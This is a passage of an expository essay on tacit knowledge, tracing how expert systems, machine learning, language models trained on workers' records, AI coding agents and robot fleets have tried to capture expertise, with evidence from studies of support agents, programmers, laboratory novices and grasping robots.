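Aldo Cimino, Campbell Soup's expert on the tall cookers that sterilize canned soup, was close to retirement, and plants depended on him when a cooker broke down. In the mid-1980s, Campbell had Texas Instruments build an expert system from interviews with him so that plant staff could diagnose common faults themselves. Unlike the nuclear agency, which later had a similar problem with Fogbank, Campbell acted before its expert had left.

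The case suited the method unusually well because there was one recognized expert, so the engineers did not have to settle disagreements, and because the cookers changed much more slowly than Digital's computers. But the interviews would miss anything Cimino did not recall, either unprompted or when shown the prototype's errors. After he retired, the company could no longer ask him about new errors, which had been the most useful step at Digital. Texas Instruments sold software for building expert systems, so its success stories warrant some caution.

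At Mrs. Fields Cookies, software took over decisions as well as giving advice. Debbi Fields had run the first shop herself, and her husband, Randy, wanted every shop to run as if she were there. Each morning, the manager entered what kind of day it was, and a program used the shop's past sales to plan how much dough to mix and when to bake. It revised the plan as the manager entered sales during the day and might suggest handing out samples if business was slow. Other software scheduled the staff.

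A simplified version shows why this was possible. If a shop sold 40, 50 and 60 cookies between ten and eleven on the last three Tuesdays, the forecast for that hour is 50. If it sells only 40 today, the program can cut the rest of the day's forecast by a fifth. Hayek's man on the spot would have known how sales were going that morning, but the shop could send this fact to headquarters as a number.

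The chain also sold a narrow range of nearly identical products, so headquarters could use much the same plan for every shop. Someone in the shop still had to notice if a batch looked wrong. The company got into financial trouble at the end of the decade, which is usually attributed to overexpansion. Good control of individual shops therefore did not prevent bad decisions about how many to open.

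### Why the rules were difficult

Expert system projects ran into several different problems, and only some of them support the conclusion that expertise is tacit, although people often treat the difficulty of building these systems as proof of it.

Experts could not always describe what they did, or tell when they had described all of it. For two of XCON's subtasks, Digital's experts insisted that they had told McDermott everything relevant. He wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules, then found that the experts were wrong. In other fields, there may be no settled knowledge to collect. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, point out that the usual method assumes the knowledge exists and that some expert can articulate it. In their own work on chip design, they had been developing new methods as well as recording old ones.

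Disagreement is a different problem, because it can arise even when experts state their views clearly. If half the specialists want one antibiotic and half want two, an engineer has to choose between the two views, or interview only one specialist and record that person's opinion as if the whole field shared it.

Rules also affect each other. Suppose the pump firm adds a fourth rule: if the shaft is jammed and the pump carries drinking water, do not use oil. For a rusty drinking-water pump, rules 3 and 4 now contradict each other. XCON's language gave priority to a rule that was a special case of another, but neither of these is, so someone has to notice the conflict and decide. With 6,200 rules there are about 19 million pairs, although most pairs are unrelated rules. McDermott reported that the additions of 1980 required almost no changes to existing rules, so this problem seems to have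 become serious only later.

At Digital, the work kept changing. Wright (1993) considered the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the program's most serious drawback. This effort has little to do with tacit knowledge, because an engineer who designs a new component can usually write down how many slots it needs. The most celebrated expert system may therefore have suffered more from Hayek's problem of changing facts than from Polanyi's problem of tacit knowledge.

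The systems also lacked common sense. When the computer scientist John McCarthy gave MYCIN a case of cholera, it recommended two weeks of antibiotics. This would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of diarrhoea long before the course ended. The specialists who supplied the rules had presumably not thought to mention that a patient must be kept alive long enough for a treatment to work.

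### Dreyfus, Collins and the defenders

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that human intelligence does not consist of following rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, applied this argument to expert systems. They thought that beginners follow rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but experts recognize what to do from long experience of similar situations. In their view, an expert who has to give a rule will go back to one learned as a beginner, and a program built from such rules will perform worse than the expert.

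The Dreyfuses' account fits McDermott's experts fairly well, since the experts were better at judging particular orders than at giving general rules. MYCIN's test is harder to reconcile with the account, because a rule-based program matched specialists on difficult cases. The Dreyfuses could reply that a knowledge base may cover more than any one specialist remembers, and that this breadth compensates for its lack of judgement. Yu and colleagues attributed part of MYCIN's success to its detailed knowledge base and to its never leaving out a rare disease.

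Collins argued in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that people who use such programs supply much of the missing knowledge without noticing. A calculator converts 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres, but someone filling in a form knows to write 175. Similarly, MYCIN started from a written summary of each case, so someone had already examined the patient and decided which findings to record. On this view, the test compared MYCIN with physicians only on the work that follows the examination.

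Defenders replied that the systems were useful whether or not they reproduced human expertise. Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii made this case with examples from business in *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988). XCON is strong evidence for it, because Digital needed correct orders and it didn't matter whether the program produced them the way an employee would.

It is less clear how many other systems were useful. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) called their system one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational, although many companies were building them by then. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), who worked in the field, contrasted unrealistic expectations with actual projects and gave guidelines for choosing suitable tasks. McDermott said he had been lucky in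 his choice of task. He had nearly started with an older line of computers that had more than ten times as many components and less specific constraints. If he had, he thought, Digital would probably never have adopted the program.

### Writing down common sense

In 1984, Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc at a research consortium in Texas to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked. He thought these systems failed outside their specialities because they contained no everyday facts, such as that people who die stay dead. His staff wrote such facts in a logical language, and he hoped the program would eventually have enough of them to learn the rest by reading.

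Everyday facts turned out to need many qualifications. An early version of Cyc included the fact that people have no electrical parts. When told that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor, it treated Fred and the razor as one object with electrical parts, and queried whether he was still a person while he shaved. Someone then had to add a distinction that no human would think of making. Statements can also be true in one setting and false in another, as statements about vampires can be true within a novel but false outside it, so the staff divided the knowledge base into separate contexts.

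Lenat's team and their successors worked on Cyc for decades and wrote millions of statements. Some organizations found uses for it, but it never learned by reading the way Lenat had hoped. This suggests that people know a very large number of things they have never needed to say, though a larger project might have succeeded in writing down common sense.

### Learning from examples

The other response was to collect experts' decisions instead of asking them for rules. The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed ID3, a program that built a series of questions from cases whose answers were already known.

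Suppose the pump firm has records of eight jammed pumps, four of them rusty. Three of the four that stood idle for over a month were rusty, but only one of the other four was. Of the four pumps kept outdoors, two were rusty, and so were two of the four kept indoors. Asking about idleness is clearly more useful. ID3 measured the uncertainty in a group of cases, where p is the share that are rusty, as

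H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Before any question, p is ½ and H is 1. After the question about idleness, p is ¾ in one group and ¼ in the other, and H is about 0.81 in both. The question about storage leaves H at 1. The program therefore uses the question about idleness first, without a mechanic having to tell it that idle pumps rust, and then searches for the next best question within each group.

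In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. A program had learned one set from several hundred diagnosed plants, and the other came from interviews with a plant pathologist. The program's rules were right more often, but people had chosen which features of each plant to record and had supplied the diagnoses.

The economist David Autor named the underlying difficulty in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer has to specify every step, but people do many things without being able to say how. Autor used this to explain why computers had replaced a lot of clerical and production work but had made less progress with jobs that need judgement or flexibility. His examples of tacit skills include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.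 The last example now looks dated because language models routinely write such paragraphs.

Autor described two ways round the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings so that a machine needs less judgement, as Mrs. Fields had in effect done by selling the same few products everywhere, or they can have a program learn from examples. Nobody has managed to define a chair by listing its parts, because some chairs have no legs and others have no back, but a program can learn to recognize most chairs from labelled photographs. Autor doubted that this would be enough for unusual cases, where people also consider what a chair is for and so rule out a traffic cone, which has roughly the right shape but is unsuitable for sitting on.

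Later programs needed less help, because neural networks learn which features of a photograph matter without someone listing them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, go further than Autor and say that AI trained on records of experts at work, such as transcripts, overcomes the paradox. Such training does remove the need for an expert to state a rule, which was a large part of Feigenbaum's bottleneck. But if half the specialists would have prescribed one drug and half two, their records will disagree as well. A program trained on last year's orders would also still have trouble with this year's components.

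## Language models trained on workers' records

Language models learn to predict the next word in a piece of text, and they can learn from what people wrote while doing their jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the example of an email refusing an employee a raise. A model will usually write something professional and conciliatory because its training text included many such emails, although no programmer has defined "conciliatory" or listed when to use that tone.

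Training on workers' records avoids part of Polanyi's paradox. But a model can learn only from what was recorded, and some kinds of work leave far better records than others.

### Three ways to get know-how into a model

A company can take a model that already writes fluently and train it further on its own records, which is called fine-tuning. Suppose the pump firm keeps transcripts of its chats with customers. When a customer reports that the motor hums and the shaft does not turn, the best mechanics usually ask how long the pump has stood idle. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program calculates an error

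error = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the word the mechanic actually typed. If p is 0.1, the error is about 2.3. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that fix how it behaves, to make p larger. At a p of 0.5, the error is only about 0.7. After enough transcripts, the model will tend to suggest the question about idleness at the right moment, even if no mechanic has ever mentioned a rule about it. It will also learn the habits of the worst mechanics, unless somebody marks which chats went well.

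Another way is to have a program look things up in the company's documents while it is answering. It often does this by turning each passage, and the customer's question, into a list of numbers called a vector. It then compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, which would suggest that the passages they represent are about much the same thing. Unrelated passages score close to 0. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more.) The program shows the employee the best matches or adds them to the text the model works from. If the firm changes a procedure, someone only has to edit the document, whereas a model trained on old transcripts may keep suggesting the old procedure until somebody retrains it. But the program can only find knowledge that somebody has written down.

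A company can also record people's screens, clicks and typing as they do a task. A model can then learn to repeat the steps or turn them into instructions. Recordings include small actions that nobody would think to mention in an interview, but they leave out the reasons. A recording of Omar in the pump-parts office would show him asking one regular customer for payment in advance, but not that he did so because that customer often pays late.

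### A tool for 5,000 support agents

The best evidence on fine-tuning comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. They followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The customers were small businesses in the United States. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and much of that time was spent working out what was wrong.

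Another firm supplied the tool, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The supplier had fine-tuned the model on past chats, labelled to show whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. The tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and agents ignored more than half of them.

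The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, which only two people were qualified to lead, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers avoided sending a whole team to the same session because customers would have had to wait. According to *Generative AI at Work*, the average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021. For several months, some agents had the tool while teammates did the same job without it.

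This helps to separate the effect of the tool from other changes, such as the arrival of tax season. Suppose an agent solves 2.0 problems an hour before getting the tool and 2.5 afterwards, while agents without it improve from 1.7 to 1.9 over the same months. The estimated effect is

(2.5 − 2.0) − (1.9 − 1.7) = 0.3

problems an hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, which also allowed for how long each agent had been in the job. They too arrived at 0.3, a gain of about 15%. A simpler comparison gave 24%, partly because the agents who got the tool had already been solving more problems than the others.

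With the tool, the least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. New agents started at about 1.8 problems an hour. They took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 without the tool, but only two months if they had it from the start. The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of their problems when they used the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted these agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

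Managers chose which agents got the tool and when, so the rollout was not a randomized trial. The company had earlier run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents. The 22 who received the tool improved about as much as agents in the later rollout, but the researchers could not identify the control group and had to compare the 22 with other colleagues.

### When the tool stopped working

The tool occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. If agents had only been copying suggestions, they should have returned to their old speed during these outages.

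When no suggestions appeared on the screen, agents who had used the tool for a month finished chats about as quickly as they had before they got it. After three months, agents were faster than before, even without suggestions. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Agents may have learned by trying an unfamiliar reply, such as a recap of the problem so far, and seeing that the customer responded well.

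This is reasonable evidence that people learned something but poor evidence of how much. Outages were rare, and customers may have had different problems on those days. The estimated time savings were larger during outages (15–25%) than when the tool was working (10–15%), which is hard to believe. The researchers also knew only how long each of these chats lasted, so they couldn't tell whether an agent had learned a better method or had just hurried the customer away.

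### Experts' practice or good scripts?

An early abstract of *Generative AI at Work* suggests that the model spreads the "potentially tacit knowledge" of more able workers. In a revised abstract, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call what it spreads the workers' "best practices". The revised wording is easier to defend because a best practice may be tacit or may simply be a good script.

Some of the tool's suggestions were plainly stock phrases that a manager could have written into a script, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". The tool also improved agents' English, especially in the Philippines, but a model trained on general text could have done that without training on chats by the company's experts. The links to documents may have helped agents with unfamiliar problems. Chats became 15% shorter for the problems an agent had met least often, compared with 10% for the most frequent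 ones.

The researchers also looked for signs that weaker agents were starting to write like stronger ones. The average cosine similarity between chats by high-skilled and low-skilled agents was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. For comparison, one agent's own chats from month to month scored 0.67. The weaker agents' writing also changed more than the stronger agents' did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this only suggestive, since customers also affect what a chat contains. Another difficulty is that two agents who paste in the same suggestions will write more alike even if those suggestions were not derived from the experts' work.

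The best agents asked more questions than other agents before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but meant they wasted less time on the wrong problem. Their managers often failed to pass this method on, and told slow agents to reduce their handling time without explaining how. The method can be stated in one sentence, so it is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people could have stated but hadn't.

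Knowing which question to ask is harder to write down. If a customer can't track her employees' hours on business trips, the right answer depends on which version of the software she has. If it's the premium version, something is broken and the agent has to find the fault, but if it's the standard version, she needs to upgrade. A script could cover this case, but the company would need a huge number of them, and writing them all would probably cost more than they were worth. Nelson and Winter thought firms left a lot of knowledge tacit for this reason. A model changes this trade-off because it can learn thousands of such details from chats the company has already stored.

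So the gains probably came mostly from better English and know-how that people could have written down but hadn't. The study gives little reason to think that the tool passed on skills nobody could have described. Researchers could test this by training one model on top performers' chats and another on average agents' chats, then giving each to a similar group of novices. If both groups improved equally, the top performers' special practices could not explain the gain.

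The study also provides no evidence about group-held knowledge, because the agents worked individually and the quality of one agent's work didn't directly affect anyone else's. Even a perfect copy of the best agent's skill would reproduce only what one person could already do.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a later trial at the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The researchers worked with Taobao's owner, Alibaba, which randomly gave some support agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. These agents worked faster and got better ratings, but the assistant made no significant difference to how many customers came back within three days with the same problem. The weakest agents gained the most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back.

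Those top agents were more sceptical of the suggestions than their colleagues and used them less, so careless copying is an unlikely explanation. Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted the way these agents worked. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and when the top performers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply. An expert's routine for managing several chats may be partly tacit, and a tool meant only to draft text could disrupt it.

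### Programmers who already knew the code

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied people who had much more knowledge of their own. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were open-source, meaning anyone could read the code, and averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For each job, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

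The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Beforehand, the programmers expected S to be −24%, meaning that AI would save them about a quarter of their time. Afterwards, they believed it had been −20%. It was actually +19%, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. (The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%, but the coin tosses had happened to assign slightly harder jobs to AI, and the 19% figure corrects for this.)

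Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Four were that the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew the code very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI's output was unreliable. The fifth was that the tools lacked what the researchers call implicit repository context. Programmers reported that the AI did not use important tacit knowledge about their projects. For instance, a programmer might know that a strange-looking line of code is there because an old program elsewhere depends on it, and an AI that sees only the line might remove it.

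The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from what the programmers said. The slowdown was larger on jobs they knew better, which fits the explanation, but this could also be because people who already do a job quickly have less time to save. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The researchers warn that the trial was too small to confirm any single explanation.

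Some of the missing context may not have been tacit. In early tests on several of the same projects, AI programs working alone often got the main part of a job right but left out documentation or tests, or broke style rules. A project can write down its requirements for these things, and some of these projects had long contribution guides. Nobody had fine-tuned the models on these projects, as the supplier had done with the support company's chats. Becker and colleagues think such fine-tuning might help. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the programmers' knowledge was impossible to record or the tools just hadn't been given the records.

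The trial also illustrates the limits of recording people at work. The researchers went through 143 hours of the programmers' screen recordings by hand, labelling each person's activity at intervals of about ten seconds. Programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking. They also spent somewhat more time with nothing happening on the screen. When the screen was still, a programmer might have been working out why the old program needs a strange line, or might have been away from the desk.

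The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues said at the time that better models might speed up the same programmers on the same projects. The models available in 2026 are much more capable.

### Novices in a laboratory

Support agents and programmers work in text, which language models can produce, but laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices, some of whom had help from language models. Models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, including questions about planning and troubleshooting experiments. The researchers wanted to know whether models would also help beginners in a real laboratory, partly because of concern that models could help people acquire dangerous skills. They registered their plans in advance and had the results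 judged independently. Earlier trials of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or had been very short.

Of the novices who had help from a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who didn't. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five, which is too few to tell whether the models helped or hindered. A rough 95% range for the models' effect runs from cutting the completion rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it.

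The trial shows more clearly that nearly everyone failed, with or without a model. That would make sense if laboratory skill takes practice or in-person guidance, as it did for the physicists who had to learn how much grease to put on a thread. But the novices may also have asked the wrong questions or misunderstood good answers, in which case the model contained useful knowledge that they could not get at. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

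### AI agents inside companies

Companies now also use AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files, changing code and running tests. They have made the most visible progress in software, where much of the information they need is already in files. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that Minions, the AI agents at the payments company Stripe, produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week that contain nothing written by a human. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it.

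These figures come from the companies themselves, but they make it hard to argue that AI can't work with a firm's private code. They are less informative about unwritten knowledge, because they don't show how hard the changes were, how many attempts failed or how much an engineer had to explain first. An engineer might ask an agent to fix a billing error and tell it to leave the old invoicing system alone because the auditors still use it. The agent may then do the job perfectly, but the engineer supplied the knowledge that wasn't in the files. Collins made the same point about the people who used expert systems.

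Data on whole teams suggest that people still have a lot to add or correct. *Vibe Coding* cites figures from Faros AI, a company that monitors how software teams work, for 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual programmers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Reviewers may be catching mistakes that only someone who knows the system would notice. They may also just have more code to read, though that alone would not explain why each change causes more incidents. Since Faros did not assign AI to teams at random, other changes at these companies could also be responsible.

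### Can a model have tacit knowledge?

Whether a model knows any of this depends partly on what counts as knowing. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge. Roughly, a system tacitly knows something if a single internal state represents it and causes all the behaviour the knowledge would explain.

Two hypothetical programs answer questions about France. The first stores a separate answer to every question. The second has a single internal state that represents Paris as the capital, and it uses that state to answer questions about the capital, the seat of government and the best city for visiting ministries. If an engineer changes that state to represent Lyon, all three answers change together, whereas in the first program the engineer would have to change each answer separately. On Davies's account, only the second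 program tacitly knows that Paris is the capital.

Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding argues that certain features of language models allow them to do so, and that a model can therefore know something rather than merely produce the right words. But this isn't tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since people can put a fact such as Paris being the capital of France into words. Her argument leaves open whether a model trained on support chats has an expert's feel for when a customer is about to lose patience.

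Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne take a more sceptical view in their article *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). They argue that the intelligence people see in language models belongs to the humans whose words the models learn from. In their account, new scientific knowledge starts as talk within small groups of experts, and some of it later gets into print. Models learn mainly from print, so they miss both the newest ideas and the judgements experts use to decide which ideas deserve attention.

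They give an example from the TEA laser. Its large capacitor was about the size of a car battery, and anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally have put it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, and the laser failed. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the wire short, and they did not need to know why this worked. Scientists only later described the difference in terms of inductance. A model trained on today's literature could presumably explain it, but one trained on the literature of the time would have had only the diagram.

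In another example, Collins sent some physicists a professionally written paper that rejected the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. The physicists decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, because it read like other papers by opponents of relativity, and for similar reasons that they would be unlikely to state in print. A model might reach the same conclusion from patterns in the literature, but Collins and Thorne think that relying on such patterns would also rule out every radical new idea.

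Collins and Thorne tested their view with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host opens a different box, shows a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three, because the first choice had a one in three chance of being the car. Their version is set after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried recommended switching. Ten people all raised the possibility that survivors would rather have a goat, in which case it is better to keep the first box, which holds a goat two times out of three.

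The contrast is striking, but the experiment was small. Collins and Thorne also excluded four of the fourteen human replies, two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the original solution. The puzzle omits what the contestant wants, so the models' answer was not exactly wrong. Collins and Thorne predict that models will soon handle this puzzle because people will have discussed it in writing. If so, improvement on it can't count against their theory, and critics would have to keep inventing new puzzles. Their claim that models will never exceed human understanding goes well beyond this evidence. They themselves accept that machines can contribute to sciences whose methods experts no longer dispute.

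Their point about access is stronger, and it helps explain the difference between the support agents and the programmers. Support agents mostly type to customers, so the company already had a record of nearly everything its experts did. Programmers also keep records of a project, but they may have settled many questions in conversations that nobody saved.

A company could record those conversations too. Collins and Thorne agree that models may soon learn from speech, but doubt that hearing experts talk would be enough, because people acquire expertise through a structured apprenticeship. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and came to understand their field well. He thinks he still could not judge a paper quite as they do, because he never had their earlier training in physics as a whole.

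## Robot fleets that pool their experience

People usually pass on bodily skills slowly, to one learner or a small group at a time. The Russian physicist who knew how to hang a sapphire crystal went to Glasgow twice before the physicists there could do it, and someone from Glasgow later took the skill to Stanford in person. When robots run the same control program, engineers can copy what one has learned to the rest without such visits.

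In fleet learning, each robot records what its sensors detected and how it moved. People or programs mark which attempts succeeded. Engineers then train one control program on the recordings from every robot and install the new version across the fleet. As the robots work, they produce more recordings for the next round of training. The program is usually a neural network, so its skill is stored in its weights, like a language model's.

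### Google's grasping arms

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms pick household objects out of bins. The arms made about 800,000 attempts in two months, and staff only had to switch on the system and change the objects. The arms started with random movements, which worked 10–30% of the time. Each arm checked its own attempts by measuring the gap between its fingers. If they stopped more than a centimetre apart, it had presumably caught something. This test missed thin objects, so the arm also dropped whatever it was holding and compared photographs of the bin from before and after.

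The researchers trained a network, g, to estimate the probability p that a movement would end in a successful grasp:

p = g(camera image, movement)

To choose a movement, the system scored 64 random candidates, picked the best six and generated new candidates similar to those. After three rounds it started the best movement, then took another picture and chose again. It closed the fingers once closing them immediately was at least 90% as likely to work as moving further. If moving further had a 0.80 probability of working and closing immediately had 0.75, the ratio was about 0.94, so the arm would close its fingers.

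The system got better with more experience. Trained on about the first eighth of the attempts, it failed on 47.5% of grasps in a test with new objects. With half the attempts it failed on 25%, and with all of them on 17.5%. A hand-designed system failed on 50.8%. The later attempts were also more successful and produced more pictures each, so the number of attempts doesn't explain all of the improvement.

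The arms' cameras pointed at slightly different angles, and their fingers wore down unevenly over the months. Training on all of the arms produced a program that could cope with such differences, while a program trained on one arm might not have. The program also learned a way of grasping that the researchers describe as non-obvious. It picked up hard objects with a finger on either side, but pushed one finger into the middle of a sponge or a paper tissue.

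### Learning from other kinds of robot

Google's arms were nearly alike, but robotics laboratories own many different machines. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 sets of recordings from 34 laboratories, with more than a million attempts by 22 kinds of robot. They trained programs on data from nine kinds of robot arm and tested them on six robots to see whether robots gained from each other's experience.

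The programs received a camera image and a written instruction, and produced seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Robots used these numbers differently. One might treat them as a position to reach and another as a speed, so the same numbers could produce quite different movements.

Laboratories with little data gained the most. A program trained on the pooled recordings beat the laboratory's own program in four of five cases, and its average success rate was 50% higher. On Google's robot, which had plenty of its own data, a small program succeeded 92% of the time when trained only on that data and 73% when trained on the pooled recordings. A much larger program trained on the pooled recordings reached 91%, which suggests that the small one lacked the capacity to learn from so many robots.

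The best evidence that skills transferred between robots comes from tasks that were missing from the Google robot's recordings but present in those of another arm, the WidowX. A large program trained without other robots' data succeeded on 27.3% of these tasks, and one trained on the pooled data succeeded on 75.8%. Removing the main set of WidowX recordings from the pool lowered success to 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain seems to have depended on recordings from one other kind of robot. O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots that were new to the program or had very different sensors.

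### Ninety-six robots packing phones

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet doing longer jobs. The two-armed robots, all the same model from the company AgiBot, worked on arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, plugging in a charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone into a box with its accessories. The researchers used 96 robots for packing phones and 16 or 32 for each of the other tasks.

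People taught the robots a great deal before the fleet practised alone. They first steered the robots through each task by remote control, and the researchers trained a program to imitate the movements. The program succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. The robots then tried the tasks while people watched and took over when something went wrong. Training on these corrections raised the average to 81.0%. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table, and the average rose to 97.3%.

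In this last stage, the program imitated only successful attempts, but used the failures to decide which parts of them to practise:

1. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of its recording from just before the end. At 30 frames a second, that is 90 frames.
2. It turns each frame into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for stretches that look similar, allowing for some difference in speed.
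4. It picks the ten closest stretches, adds a second of recording on either side, and trains the program on them more often.

The system measures how close two frames are by the distance between their lists. For the short lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. It then averages the distances d over the matched pairs of frames:

c = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₉₀) / 90

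A low c means that another robot was in nearly the same position and went on to succeed. When 16 robots packed phones, the program succeeded 86.7% of the time with this search and 64.2% without it.

A larger fleet usually produced a better program. For the phones, success started at 79.2% and reached 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96. With only eight robots, the extra training made the program worse, perhaps because the robots' successes didn't cover enough of the situations in which they failed. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much experience as 16. The comparison doesn't show whether 16 robots could have done as well by practising for longer.

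Long jobs require high reliability at each step because errors accumulate, as they do in chip factories. The robot has to place five items and close the box. If these six steps fail independently, a 79.2% success rate for the whole job means each step works about 96.2% of the time (0.962⁶ ≈ 0.79). A 98.3% success rate requires each step to work about 99.7% of the time.

The programs' skill carried over to two robots of the same model that had supplied none of the training data. The programs also beat human operators on every task, by 98.3% to 75% on packing phones. But the operators controlled the robots remotely, and people packing phones by hand would presumably do better than 75%.

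Even without demonstrations, the fleet needed a lot of human work. In just under seven hours one day, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, and people had to judge the results, reset the tables and watch for danger. The system recorded 30 faults, such as computers running out of memory and problems with batteries or joints. Its software could restart a failed control program, but people had to repair the hardware. The faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time.

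### One program for many jobs

The phone-packing program could only pack phones, but in *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single program for eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. Most of the researchers worked for AgiBot, which also made the 16 robots they used. The robots practised for four hours and produced about 60 hours of recordings, including moments when people took over. A central computer sent them an updated program every 50 training steps.

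The reported average success rate of 95% includes partial credit. On the longer tasks, evaluators scored each step and gave half marks for small imperfections, so a robot that completed seven of eight steps would score 87.5% even if it never brought the tea to the table. The average on these tasks was 0.91, still a substantial improvement over the 0.68 scored by a program trained only on demonstrations.

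Physical Intelligence, an American company, has published some of the broadest claims. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, first trained a program on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robot. Robots then practised particular jobs, and a second network estimated how much longer each job would take. Suppose it expects 100 more steps, and ten steps later it expects only 80. The advantage of those ten steps is

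100 − 80 − 10 = 10

because the robot got 20 steps closer to finishing in the time it would normally take to get ten steps closer. The training marks such actions as better than expected, so engineers can later ask the program for actions of that kind. This lets it learn from mediocre attempts without treating them all as good examples.

Physical Intelligence says this practice more than doubled robots' speed on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded new kinds of laundry for more than two hours in an unfamiliar home. The company also reports that a robot belonging to its partner Ultra packed customers' orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

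*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later program from the same company can follow instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that are new to it. The program also folded a T-shirt on a kind of robot that had never practised folding laundry. It did as well as expert remote operators did on their first attempts with that robot, though the operators may have improved quickly after that.

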